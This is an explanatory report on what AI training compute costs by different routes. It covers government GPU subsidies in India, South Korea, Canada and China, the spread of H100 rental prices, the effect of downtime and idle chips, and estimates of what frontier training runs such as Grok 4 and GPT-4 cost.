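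India's official price for subsidised compute is ₹65 ($0.72) per GPU-hour. *Democratising AI in India* (2026), from the government's Press Information Bureau, gives that figure for more than 38,000 GPUs and describes it as nearly a third of the global average. The rates on IndiaAI's portal are much higher. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* listed a server with eight H100s at ₹1,224 an hour on 13 March 2026, or ₹153 per GPU-hour.

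The two figures are consistent if the portal shows prices before the subsidy and ₹65 is an average after it. *Fund of Funds to Support Development of AI Infrastructure* (2025), a February 2025 parliamentary answer from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, gives the average bid as ₹115.85 per GPU-hour for all chips and ₹150 for the more powerful ones. The second number is almost the same as the portal's H100 rate. Taking the reported 40% subsidy off the first gives ₹69.50, close to the official ₹65. The lowest bids in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) also match the portal's rates for AMD's MI300X and Intel's Gaudi 2. IndiaAI's guide doesn't mention the subsidy, so this explanation is an inference, but a fairly safe one.

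| Chip, in servers of eight | Portal rate per chip-hour, March 2026 | After a 40% subsidy | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B200 | ₹323 | ₹194 | $2.15 |
| AMD MI300X | ₹177 | ₹106 | $1.18 |
| NVIDIA H100 | ₹153 | ₹92 | $1.02 |
| NVIDIA H200 | ₹141 | ₹84 | $0.94 |
| NVIDIA A100, 80 GB | ₹136 | ₹82 | $0.91 |
| NVIDIA L40S | ₹68 | ₹41 | $0.45 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | ₹58 | ₹35 | $0.38 |

Even after the subsidy, every chip that developers normally use to train large models costs more than ₹65. The average is probably that low because the portal also offers weaker chips such as the L40S. The comparison with a global average is still roughly right for the H100. Its subsidised price of $1.02 was 36% of the SemiAnalysis composite of about $2.82 in early 2026 and 43% of the one-year contract price in March.

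Some of the portal's prices make little sense to a buyer. Four H200s cost ₹1,020 an hour and eight cost ₹1,125, so the second four add only ₹105. The single-card version of the H100 costs ₹251 per chip in a server of eight, though it is slower than the version that costs ₹153. An old A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory costs ₹397, more than a B200. The odd pricing is probably due to different companies winning the bidding for different configurations. Users can save a lot by comparing configurations before applying.

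### The subsidy and its limits in India

Most sources put the subsidy at up to 40%. *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) quotes cloud consultant Abhijeet Kate as saying that vouchers typically cover 40% to 60% of a user's costs. No official figure in these sources supports the upper end of his range.

The government may treat companies that build foundation models, the large general models on which others build applications, more generously. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* repeats a report by the news site Moneycontrol that the state pays their whole compute bill. The claim comes from one unnamed person, and the article's figures don't support it. Sarvam, a start-up that received 4,096 H100s, had a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore for a project costing ₹246.71 crore, or 40%. If that was all the help it got, Sarvam had to find the remaining ₹148 crore,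 about $16 million. The government could have covered the rest in another form, such as by buying shares.

In India, start-ups, small and medium-sized firms, researchers and public bodies can apply for subsidised compute. According to *Democratising Compute in India*, from the Takshashila Institution, a policy think tank, a start-up needs official recognition and experience in AI, and a researcher needs an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with at least five citations each) or an equivalent record. The portal automatically approves requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours once a month, and a committee reviews anything larger. Almost any serious training run goes to the committee, because 5,000 GPU-hours is only enough to run one eight-GPU server for 26 days. Europe's Fast Lane handles requests ten times as large in four working days.

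Kate also says users can lease chips for only seven days at a time, which he considers a real risk for companies that adapt existing models. A seven-day lease of one eight-GPU server supplies 1,344 GPU-hours. The limit can't apply to everyone, because Sarvam's project cost would pay for 4,096 H100s for 164 days at ₹153 per GPU-hour. If it applies to ordinary users, they can save a checkpoint and continue under a new lease, but may have to wait for one.

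### Idle chips and downtime in India

Europe has more applicants than it can serve, while India's portal has had unused GPUs. In February 2026, the Takshashila Institution counted just over 300 users on the portal and 15,114 of about 40,000 GPUs in use (38%). The institution suggests that slow approvals may be the cause.

The official totals also point to low use, though they probably leave out the companies that build foundation models. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that 237 projects had received approval for 9.3 million GPU-hours by August, which the 38,000 chips could supply in about ten days. Sarvam's project alone would have paid for about 16 million GPU-hours at the portal's H100 rate, so actual use is probably higher than the official total. Nobody has published a complete count.

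In October, Business Standard still reported weak uptake and said the cloud companies would probably offer their chips to foreign customers. They had a strong reason to, since a one-year H100 contract on the wider market paid 56% more in May than the portal's $1.70. The government plans to buy five years of GPU time, which would give providers steadier income.

Besides paperwork, price and lack of need could explain the low use. Indian users pay about 60% of the portal price, while a European start-up pays nothing. Many Indian companies don't need a large training cluster. Kanishk Agrawal, a technology executive whom Singh interviewed, says his firm mostly adapts and runs existing models because building one from scratch takes too much compute and data. Kate estimates that training accounts for about 80% of the GPU-hours consumed, but that more than 60% of the start-ups asking for chips want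 them for running models.

Omprakash Subbarao, who heads the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that much of the available hardware is better suited to running models than to training frontier ones. He also pointed to past downtime at AIRAWAT, a public AI supercomputer, and argued that users need enforceable guarantees of service. If an outage wastes a fifth of the hours a user has paid for, an H100 priced at $1.02 an hour costs $1.28 per usable hour.

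Even so, the programme has produced trained models, and the government presented three in November 2026, according to Financial Express. The largest, EKA-1, has 26 billion parameters, and the start-up Socket AI trained it on 7.5 trillion tokens. Another start-up, ZenteiQ, trained the other two on Google's TPUs.

### South Korea's nearly free chips

South Korea's government bought its chips and placed them in the data centres of private cloud companies, according to *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026) in the OECD's policy database. The Ministry of Science and ICT spent about 1.46 trillion won, roughly $1 billion, on 13,000 GPUs, which NHN Cloud, Naver Cloud and Kakao run. About 10,500 serve government projects, and the companies keep the other 2,700 for their own use, probably as part of their payment for hosting the rest.

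The budget works out to about $75,000 per chip, compared with $47,000 per chip in CloudRift's price for a B200 server. The budget presumably also covers networks, installation and some operating costs.

In December 2025, the ministry invited proposals for the first 2,296 H200s and 2,040 B200s. Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Support 4,000 Government-Secured GPUs* sets out the terms:

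- universities and research institutes pay nothing
- companies pay 5% to 10% of the market price, and companies led by young people pay half of that
- each project gets between 16 and 256 H200s, or between 16 and 128 B200s, for up to 12 months
- projects that want at least 64 H200s or 32 B200s also have to pass an interview

Experts judged proposals on expected impact, feasibility and the applicant's ability, and gave extra points to companies outside the capital region. Applications closed on 28 January 2026, and the government planned to start allocating chips in February, so a company that was ready when the call opened would have waited at least six weeks for them.

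A company that got the maximum of 256 H200s for a year would have 2.24 million GPU-hours. These would have cost $10.1 million at the $4.50 an hour that Nebius charged for an H200 until the end of September 2026. If the ministry uses a similar market price, the company would pay between $0.5 million and $1 million. This discount is far larger than India's, but the first batch of chips would cover only about 25 projects of the maximum size.

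Lokmat Times' *S. Korea to allocate 10,000 Nvidia GPUs to SMEs, startups, AI projects* (2025) reports that the South Korean government will allocate about 6,000 B200s, more than half of its total, to a national project to develop Korean foundation models. A team in that project can expect much more compute than the 128 B200s open to everyone else.

A second call in 2026 offered about 2,000 more GPUs, which the ministry leases from private clouds. According to DigitalToday, at least 1,060 go to small firms and other companies, which can ask for 1 to 16 GPUs each. At least 960 go to research, where academics again pay nothing and participating companies pay 2.5% to 7.5% of the market price. These lower percentages apply to the research track, so prices may not have fallen for all companies. The ministry reserves 30% of the resources for researchers who are under 40 or have held their post for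 less than seven years.

In April, the ministry also began taking applications for its own chips year-round, so that it could quickly reassign GPUs after a cancellation. It can take chips back from users who use them poorly or for another purpose. This should prevent the low use seen in India, but a team with software problems could lose its allocation before solving them.

### Vouchers in Canada and China

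Canada's AI Compute Access Fund pays two-thirds of the cost when a small or medium-sized company rents from a Canadian cloud, and half when it rents from a foreign one. The government funded 44 companies in May 2026.

A subsidised company pays a third of a Canadian cloud's price and half of a foreign cloud's, so a Canadian cloud can charge up to 50% more without costing the company more. In June 2026, an H100 at Nebius cost $3.85 an hour on demand. With the subsidy for foreign clouds, a Canadian company would have paid $1.93, the same as for an H100 priced at $5.78 at a Canadian cloud. Canadian clouds may therefore capture some of the subsidy by charging higher prices.

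Companies with vouchers also have to find the chips themselves. When on-demand H100s sold out in early 2026, they still had to compete for contracts, and those that had to prepay needed the cash before the fund repaid its share. But they could choose their supplier and didn't have to wait for time on a particular public machine.

Chinese cities also issue compute vouchers, but reports of their value differ widely. Press reports put Shanghai's subsidy at 80%, while the city's own page lists 30%. The five-year H100 offer near Shanghai, at a little over $2 per GPU-hour, would cost the customer about $1.44 with a 30% subsidy or $0.41 with an 80% subsidy, if it qualified. The higher figure may apply only to a special category of user, so the official 30% is the safer figure for budgeting.

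## How far apart are the prices when compared on one basis?

The most expensive unsubsidised way to use an H100 made for eight-chip servers costs 6.4 times as much as the cheapest. Azure charges $12.29 an hour on demand, while an owner who keeps the server busy pays $1.91. Most of that gap comes from different terms and services. In October 2026, list prices for the same product, a cluster booked for a few weeks, were only 18% apart.

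### The H100 by every route

All rows in the table are for the server version of the H100. The price per FLOP assumes that every chip runs at 41% of its dense peak, the share Meta reported for Llama 3, so it varies only with the hourly price. An asterisk marks a figure based on prices from before most of the 2026 rise. The hyperscaler prices come from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026).

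| Route | Price per GPU-hour | Price per 10^18 FLOP | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler, on demand | $6.88–$12.29 | $4.71–$8.42 | October 2026 |
| Hyperscaler, one-year reservation (Google, Azure) | $7.67–$7.87 | $5.26–$5.39 | October 2026 |
| Hyperscaler, three-year reservation (Google, Azure) | $4.86–$5.41 | $3.33–$3.70 | October 2026 |
| Hyperscaler spot, one server (Azure, Google) | $2.64–$7.31 | $1.81–$5.01 | October 2026 |
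| Neocloud, on demand | $3.99–$6.16 | $2.73–$4.22 | October 2026 |
| Neocloud, completed rentals | $2.74 | $1.88 | October 2026 |
| Neocloud, one-year contract | $2.65 | $1.82 | May 2026 |
| Five-year contract near Shanghai, asking price | $2.05 | $1.40 | September 2026 |
| Owned server, always busy | $1.91* | $1.31 | January 2026 |
| Owned server, busy half the time | $3.81* | $2.61 | January 2026 |
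| Indian government portal, price to the user | $1.02* | $0.70 | March 2026 |
| EuroHPC, price to the user | $0 | $0 | 2026 |

The spot prices account for losing 14% of time to interruptions, as in the earlier example of a single server that the provider reclaims every ten hours. Azure's spot price is 82% below its on-demand price and Google's is 43% below, so spot capacity can be one of the cheapest options or more expensive than most neoclouds.

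The figures in two rows are probably too low for a buyer in late 2026. One-year contract prices rose after May, perhaps to as much as $3.98. The ownership figure assumes a $240,000 server, or $30,000 per chip, but in July Spheron put an H100 card without the server at $25,000 to $35,000. At $300,000 a server, the owner's cost would be $2.21 an hour.

### Who claims a spread of 3 to 10 times

The published claims mostly compare rental companies with each other. AlgeriaTech's *The 90% Pricing Gap That Reshapes AI Compute* reports a more than tenfold gap, from $1.38 for an H100 at Thunder Compute to $14.19 at Google Cloud. The figures come from an April 2026 comparison by Thunder Compute, which was the cheapest seller in it. Google's list price in Iowa works out to $11.06, so $14.19 may be the price in another region.

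Keenable's *Published H100 rates span $1.80 to $12.29 per GPU-hour* (2026) reports a 6.8-fold spread across 18 providers, but notes that its rows mix single cards, server chips and eight-chip bundles. *GPU Cloud Price Comparison* (2026), from GMI Cloud, which rents out GPUs, reports that one provider charges two to five times as much as another. The company's *The Same H100 Can Cost Under a Dollar or Nearly Fifteen* (2026) gives a range of $0.52 to $14.90, a factor of 29, and attributes it to differences in commitment, guaranteed availability and billing.

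IntuitionLabs gives the range that is easiest to take apart, because it names the product at each end. The $1.99 is for a single card on Runpod's Community Cloud, where outside hosts supply the machines. The $12.29 is for one chip in an Azure server that a customer can rent only as a block of eight. The ratio of 6.2 has three parts:

- Azure charges 1.8 times as much per chip for the eight-chip server as for its own single-GPU machine, which costs $6.98.
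- Azure's single-GPU machine costs 2.4 times as much as a card on Secure Cloud, Runpod's standard service, at $2.89.
- The Secure Cloud card costs 1.5 times as much as the Community Cloud card.

Runpod also rents the server version of the H100, for $2.69 on Community Cloud and $3.99 on Secure Cloud. The ratio of Azure's price to Runpod's then falls to 4.6 for Community Cloud and 3.1 for Secure Cloud.

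The highest price in the range, Azure's $12.29, has not changed since December 2023, when H100s were scarce. Azure did not follow when AWS cut its own price by 44% in June 2025. AWS now charges $6.88 on demand, which is less than Google or Azure charges a customer who commits for a year.

The claim that prices differ threefold holds for small customers who pay list prices, even for the same chip in the same kind of server. Prices differ tenfold only between a marketplace card and a hyperscaler's list price, or with a subsidy.

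### What the spread consists of

The table below breaks the price spread into steps. The hyperscaler price is the median on-demand list price of AWS, Oracle, Google and Azure, and the neocloud price is the median for Lambda, Runpod, Nebius and CoreWeave.

| Step | Price per H100-hour | Factor | What the higher price buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler or neocloud, both on demand | $10.53 or $4.25 | 2.5 | Services, for those who need them |
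| On demand or one-year contract | $4.25 or $2.65 | 1.6 | Freedom to leave |
| One-year contract or owned server, always busy | $2.65 or $1.91 | 1.4 | Freedom from the risk that rents fall |
| Cluster or single server, both at Lambda | $5.54–$6.16 or $3.99 | 1.4–1.5 | A network and a guaranteed block of chips |
| Owned server busy half the time or all the time | $3.81 or $1.91 | 2.0 | Nothing |
| Full price or subsidised price in India | $1.70 or $1.02 | 1.7 | Nothing extra, since the state pays the rest |

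Moving from a hyperscaler's on-demand service to an owned server combines the first three steps and cuts the price by a factor of 5.5.

The choice of provider affects the price most, but its effect is also the hardest to estimate reliably because large customers do not pay the list price. In *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026) assume that a hyperscaler gives a customer renting 2,048 B200s 75% off its on-demand price. At August 2025 prices, that customer pays $3.10 per GPU-hour, compared with $2.40 at a neocloud. The hyperscaler costs 29% more for the chips alone, and 61% more once the model adds storage, cluster software and setup time. List prices still affect large customers because their discounts are usually percentages (InfoQ, 2026), so when AWS raised a price by 15% in January, their discounted price rose by 15% too.

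A buyer who would not use a hyperscaler's extra services saves money by choosing a neocloud. Paying a hyperscaler more does not always buy a faster cluster. Patel and Nishball report that Google's older A3 Mega servers had a throughput share about 10% below average on a 70-billion-parameter model and 15% to 20% below on some others. They conclude that customers should pay Google 10% to 20% less than the average rent. Google's list price for those servers in October 2026 was $11.68 per GPU-hour, near the top of the range.

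**Commitment.** Contract prices are lower because the customer takes on the risk that rents will fall or chips will sit idle, so a contract saves money only for someone who would have used the chips anyway. On-demand customers may be paying for flexibility they don't get. InfoQ quotes an AWS user who says that this kind of capacity is rarely available on demand, and that Capacity Blocks, which customers book and pay for in advance, are the only practical way to get it. The user also complained that AWS advertises one price and charges a higher one. That was not true of the H100 in October, when it cost $5.97 in a Capacity Block and $6.88 on demand.

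Lambda charges 39% to 54% more per chip for a cluster of at least 16 H100s than for a single server, even though cluster customers commit for at least two weeks. Renting a single server saves money only for jobs that fit on it. In Cottier and colleagues' breakdown, the network between servers adds only about 20% to the cost of the rest of a cluster, so Lambda's premium probably also covers reserving a whole block of chips.

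The hyperscalers' premium nearly disappears when the comparison is between networked chips on short reservations. Google's Calendar mode, which lets customers book chips ahead, costs $5.20 per H100-hour, compared with $5.97 for an AWS Capacity Block and $5.54 to $6.16 for a Lambda cluster.

Owning chips saves the provider's profit but leaves the owner with the risk that the hardware loses value early. An owned chip also goes to waste when the owner isn't using it, while a cloud company can rent it to someone else. This is the only way renting makes compute cheaper for the economy as a whole.

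### When idle chips or failures reverse the order

The ranking of routes holds only if the buyer has enough work to keep the chips busy. The next table gives the cost per hour used for a buyer who needs chips for only part of the year. The on-demand customer pays only for hours used, here at Nebius' October price.

| Share of the year in use | Owned server | One-year contract | On demand |
|---|---|---|---|
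| 100% | $1.91 | $2.65 | $4.50 |
| 75% | $2.54 | $3.53 | $4.50 |
| 50% | $3.81 | $5.30 | $4.50 |
| 40% | $4.77 | $6.63 | $4.50 |
| 25% | $7.63 | $10.60 | $4.50 |

On-demand rental is cheaper than the contract when the chips are used less than 59% of the time, and cheaper than ownership below 42%. A contract customer who uses a quarter of the hours pays nearly as much per hour used as Google's on-demand customers. The calculation assumes that on-demand chips are always available, which was not true in early 2026, and that nobody sublets idle chips.

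Failures can reverse the order of two contracts in the same way. Nanos and colleagues estimate the chip-hours lost to each failure as

(time to notice + half the time between checkpoints + time to restart) × chips in the job + repair time × chips under repair

If each chip fails on average once in 15,000 hours, a cluster of 5,184 chips running a 4,096-chip job would have an average of 249 failures a month. Each failure would waste an average of 4,160 chip-hours if the operator needs 15 minutes to notice it, the job saves a checkpoint every hour, a restart takes 15 minutes and 64 chips are out of service for an hour. The monthly loss would be 1.04 million chip-hours, or 27.7% of the 3.73 million the customer pays for.

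SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator* gives the same downtime for a "silver" neocloud. Spare chips raise the total loss to 28.4%, compared with 13.5% at a "gold" one, whose chips fail less often. If the silver provider charges $2.25 an hour for an H100 on a one-year contract and the gold provider charges $2.65, each useful hour costs $3.14 at the silver provider and $3.06 at the gold one. The silver provider is therefore more expensive, even though its quoted price is 15% lower. Its price would have to be 17% lower for the two to cost the same per useful hour.

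These loss rates depend heavily on assumptions. For a cluster of the same size, Nanos and colleagues' article gives losses of 6% at a gold provider, 11% at a hyperscaler and 21% at a silver provider, partly because it assumes better recovery software at the first two. It also states that the silver provider takes an hour to notice a failure. With that input, the formula gives a loss of about 35% before counting any repeated work, so the published 21% does not match the stated inputs. Nebius, one of the gold providers, commissioned SemiAnalysis to model these three workloads, according to Nebius' *Calculating the Total Cost of a GPU Cluster*.

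The direction of the effect is right, and the effect grows with job size. For 64-chip research jobs, the loss in the same model is below 1% at every provider, and the lower quote is still cheaper.

### The user's price and the public's cost

Price ratios between routes stop being useful when a government pays most of the bill. A South Korean company that pays 5% of the market price gets a ratio of 20 to 1, and one led by young people can get 40 to 1. The ratio is undefined for a European start-up that pays nothing. Yet the public cost of an hour of compute may be much the same in all three cases, so the table lists user and public payments separately.

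| Scheme | User pays | Public pays | Total per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's portal, March 2026 | $1.02 | $0.68 | $1.70 |
| Canada's voucher at a foreign cloud, at Nebius' October price | $2.25 | $2.25 | $4.50 |
| EuroHPC, free time on MareNostrum 5 | $0 | about $1.70 | about $1.70 |

The EuroHPC figure is an estimate that assumes a public H100 costs as much as one whose owner borrows at 10% and keeps it busy. It leaves out the network between servers, which lowers the estimate, but governments usually borrow for less than 10%, so the assumed rate tends to raise it.

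Canadian users pay the most, and so do Canadian taxpayers, because the cost of a voucher scheme depends on the market price, and the price used here is an on-demand one. India's total is low because the rates on IndiaAI's portal are close to what cloud companies had bid by early 2025.

The schemes also differ in who pays for idle chips. A government that owns a supercomputer pays for it whether or not anyone uses it, so at 80% use the estimate for MareNostrum 5 would rise to $2.12 per hour used. In India, the private clouds pay for idle time.

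At $1.70 an hour, the public would have paid about $2.39 per 10^18 FLOP for the free hours the Mecellem developers used, because they reached 20% of peak speed. A customer on a one-year contract who reaches 41% pays $1.82 for the same amount of compute.

### When a dearer chip gives cheaper training

A newer chip makes training cheaper if its speed advantage is larger than its price premium. In MLPerf, an industry benchmark, NVIDIA trained Llama 3.1 405B to a set standard in 121 minutes on 512 GB200s. The same number of chips from the H100's generation took 269 minutes, so the GB200 was 2.2 times as fast.

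The next table shows how many times as fast as an H100 a newer chip must be to break even, which is the ratio of the two prices. The last column assumes the newer chip is 2.2 times as fast.

| Newer chip compared with an H100 | Speed-up needed to break even | Cost of training, H100 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GB200, owned, August 2025 | 1.6 | 0.72 |
| B200, Nebius on demand, October 2026 | 1.9 | 0.85 |
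| B300, Nebius on demand, October 2026 | 2.1 | 0.95 |
| GB300, owned, 2026 | 2.3 | 1.02 |
| B200, AWS Capacity Block, July–August 2026 | 2.4 | 1.07 |
| GB300, one-year contract, May–July 2026 | 2.5 | 1.15 |
| B300, AWS Capacity Block, July–August 2026 | 2.7 | 1.22 |

The GB200 figure is Patel and Nishball's estimate of full ownership cost. The AWS rows use $12.36 for the B200, from Spheron's *AWS Capacity Blocks Pricing 2026* (2026), and $14.04 for the B300, from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, compared with $5.19 for the H100 in August.

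The new generation cut the cost of training by more than a quarter for owners in 2025, but it saved most renters little or nothing in 2026. Demand for running models had raised rents more for newer chips than for the H100. By late November the market price of a B300 was 3.7 times that of an H100.

The B300 and GB300 may do better than the last column suggests. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that the GB300 trained up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 in a later round. If both results applied to the same job, a GB300 would be 3.6 times as fast as an H100, and training on a one-year contract would cost 28% less than on an H100. This is a best case because NVIDIA chose and tuned both submissions. The GB300's dense peak speed in the 16-bit format is 2.3 times the H100's, so a 3.6-fold gain would have to come from lower-precision arithmetic, memory or the faster links within a rack.

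Newer chips compare more favourably on purchase price. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that a dollar spent on a GB300 at the end of 2025 bought 2.33 times as much peak performance as a dollar spent on an H100. It measures performance as peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in the number format, which gives a GB300 about 3.8 times the performance of an H100. Together, these figures imply a price of about $42,000 for the GB300 GPU module, compared with $26,000 for the H100. At the roughly $47,000 per module in the purchase orders that Data Gravity reviewed, the advantage would be about 2.1, before the cost of the rest of the rack. It would be only about 1.3 on 16-bit peak speed alone. Epoch AI's figures are higher for Google's sixth-generation TPU (5.9) and Amazon's Trainium2 (4.4), but they are based on what the two companies pay their manufacturers, and an outside customer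 would pay more.

Software can change the price per FLOP as much as a new chip does. Patel and Nishball trained a model of GPT-3's size on 128 H100s with successive versions of NVIDIA's software. The share of the chips' peak 16-bit throughput that they achieved rose from 34% in January 2024 to 54% that December. At a constant hourly price, this cut the cost per FLOP by 37%, more than an owner saved by moving to the GB200.

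## What would a frontier training run cost by each route?

The largest training run with a published estimate produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. At the one-year contract price of May 2026, that run would cost between $650 million and $1.1 billion. A hyperscaler that already owned the chips would spend about half as much, while a customer paying Azure's list price would spend at least $3 billion.

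### The size of the run

In a summary that includes data from July 2026, Epoch AI still ranks Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 150 times the compute of Reflection's Beam. Epoch has little data on closed models released after early 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so larger runs may have taken place since.

Epoch AI also estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours. It based this on xAI's disclosures about Grok 3 and assumptions about how far the company had scaled up. xAI's statements are often vague, so both this figure and the compute estimate are uncertain. Together they imply that the chips averaged 57% of their dense peak speed, whereas Meta reached about 41% on 16,384 H100s. Either xAI did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which raises the peak speed, or the run took more than 246 million H100-hours.

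At a throughput share of 35%, 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes 400 million H100-hours, or 167,000 chips working for 100 days. This may be an underestimate. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a share of 15% to 35% for ordinary training and less for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. At 15%, the run would take 940 million H100-hours.

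### The run at each route's price

The table shows what the run would cost if it took 246 million or 400 million H100-hours, assuming no time is lost to failures. Losing a tenth of the time would raise every cost by 11%.

| Route | Price per H100-hour | Cost at 246 million hours | Cost at 400 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, on demand, October 2026 | $12.29 | $3.0 billion | $4.9 billion |
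| AWS, on demand, October 2026 | $6.88 | $1.7 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Google or Azure, three-year reservation, October 2026 | $4.86–$5.41 | $1.2–1.3 billion | $1.9–2.2 billion |
| Nebius, on demand, October 2026 | $4.50 | $1.1 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Neocloud, one-year contract, May 2026 | $2.65 | $650 million | $1.06 billion |
| Five-year contract near Shanghai, asking price, September 2026 | $2.05 | $500 million | $820 million |
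| Hyperscaler's own cluster, August 2025 | $1.42 | $350 million | $570 million |
| Indian government portal, price to the user, March 2026 | $1.02 | $250 million | $410 million |

Several of these rows are hypothetical. No provider could have rented out 167,000 H100s on demand in 2026, when even small orders were hard to fill, and India's portal has only about 38,000 chips of all kinds. The table leaves out spot capacity because a run on thousands of servers would lose a server every few minutes. For a developer of this size, the realistic choice is between a negotiated contract and ownership, and the contract costs 1.9 times as much.

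Epoch AI used two methods to estimate the cost of training Grok 4, and both gave $490 million. One multiplied the GPU-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per hour. The other added the hardware's loss of value during the run to the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The rental price was reasonable for 2025, when a one-year contract cost about $1.95 per hour, but renting the same hours would have cost a third more in May 2026. The depreciation figure depends heavily on the hardware price. At the August 2025 price of a new H100 server, Cottier and colleagues' method gives about $290 million for the same hours.

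The contract rows also assume that the developer has a use for the chips after the run. It needs them for 100 days, but a one-year contract for 167,000 H100s at $2.65 an hour each costs $3.9 billion. Buying them would cost about $5.2 billion at SemiAnalysis' estimate of $250,000 a server, including storage and the network. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, gives $3 billion to $5 billion for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, which works out to $5 billion to $8.4 billion for 167,000.

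A large developer can pay more for shorter terms. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice once its initial periods finish in early 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a measure that counts each newer chip as several H100s according to its peak speed. That makes the price at most $5.71 per H100-hour, and lower by an unknown amount because the fee also covers part of Colossus 2. At $5.71, 400 million hours would cost $2.3 billion.

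Switching to newer chips would change the cost less than switching contracts would. If GB300s also reached 35% of their peak performance, the run would need 176 million chip-hours, or 73,500 chips for 100 days. It would cost about $1.2 billion on a one-year contract at $6.75 per chip-hour and about $700 million on a six-year contract at $4.00.

Google's TPUs could cut the cost much further. An Ironwood TPU has about the same 16-bit peak speed as a GB300, so at SemiAnalysis' estimated cost of $1.03 per chip-hour, Google would spend about $180 million on the run. Anthropic, renting TPUs at $1.60 per chip-hour, would spend $280 million. Both figures assume that the TPUs average 35% of their peak speed, and a lower percentage would raise them in proportion.

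### From GPT-4 to the runs of 2026

Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to acquire, 20 times the $40 million amortised cost of the final training run, because the run used up only a small part of the chips' working life. The amortised cost of Google's Gemini Ultra, from the same year, was about $30 million.

When the researchers used cloud prices instead, their cost estimates were about twice as high on average. They consider these estimates too high for frontier models, because the developers own their chips or have private agreements with a cloud company. They trust the cloud method more for estimating how fast costs grow. It gives growth of 2.5-fold a year, compared with 2.4-fold for amortised costs.

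| Model or year | Estimated cost of the final run | How the estimate works |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | $40 million | Amortised hardware and energy |
| GPT-4.5, trained in 2024 | about $390 million | Chips × days × rental price |
| Grok 4, 2025 | $490 million | Rental price, and amortised hardware and energy |
| A frontier run in 2026 | about $1.5 billion | Scenario model |
| A frontier run in late 2027 | $1–3 billion | Projection |

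The GPT-4.5 figure comes from Epoch AI's ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The geometric mean of each range (63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12) gives 185 million GPU-hours and a cost of $390 million. Epoch's researchers have also used a round figure of $200 million for the same run, so the estimate could be off by a factor of two.

*Sovereign by necessity?* cites a faster growth rate from Epoch AI, 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, growth of 2.4-fold a year would bring the cost to about $310 million by July 2025, and growth of 3.5-fold would bring it to $740 million. Grok 4's $490 million falls between the two. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that developers were likely to spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year. No published estimate for a 2024 run reaches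 half that.

The figures for 2026 and 2027 are much weaker evidence because they are extrapolations. The $1.5 billion comes from *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), which models several futures for the industry. At $2.65 an hour and a 35% throughput share, that sum would buy only 1.4 times the compute of Grok 4. If training compute kept to Epoch AI's long-run trend of fivefold growth a year, a run in mid-2026 would use 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP and cost $5.3 billion on the same terms. No published estimate shows that anyone has completed such a run.

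A newer model can cost less to train than its predecessor. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 because developers had found ways to make reinforcement learning and other late-stage training far more productive. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on the main stage and $2 million on the late stage could match the result by spending $20 million and $2 million. The cheaper final run did not make the model cheap to develop, because finding the better method took many experiments.

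### Experiments, failed runs and staff

Before a large run, a developer tests designs at smaller scale, generates training data and trains models it never releases. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, says a lab wants to be sure its method is right before it commits to a long and costly run.

Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run. Including this extra compute raised their estimate of GPT-4's amortised hardware cost to $90 million. Multiplying Grok 4's $490 million by the same factors gives a range of $590 million to $2 billion.

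They also estimated the cost of research staff for four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total development cost when the researchers counted stock as pay, and about a fifth to a third when they did not. Gemini Ultra had the highest percentage. Its paper lists 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4. To estimate staff costs from these lists, the researchers had to guess how much of their time each person spent on the model. The median guess was 20% for the models other than Gemini. They caution against applying these percentages to later models.

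Company accounts show a larger gap between the final run and the rest of the compute spending. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from documents OpenAI had shown to investors. It counts $3 billion for training and $2 billion for research, apart from the $1.8 billion spent on running models for users. The documents listed $1 billion for research, spread over "multiple years", and Epoch AI reached $2 billion by assuming that meant two years. The final runs of the models OpenAI released cost about $480 million, mostly for GPT-4.5. Denain and Wu later made the same comparison for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had published their compute spending before listing in Hong Kong.

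| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Final runs of released models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |
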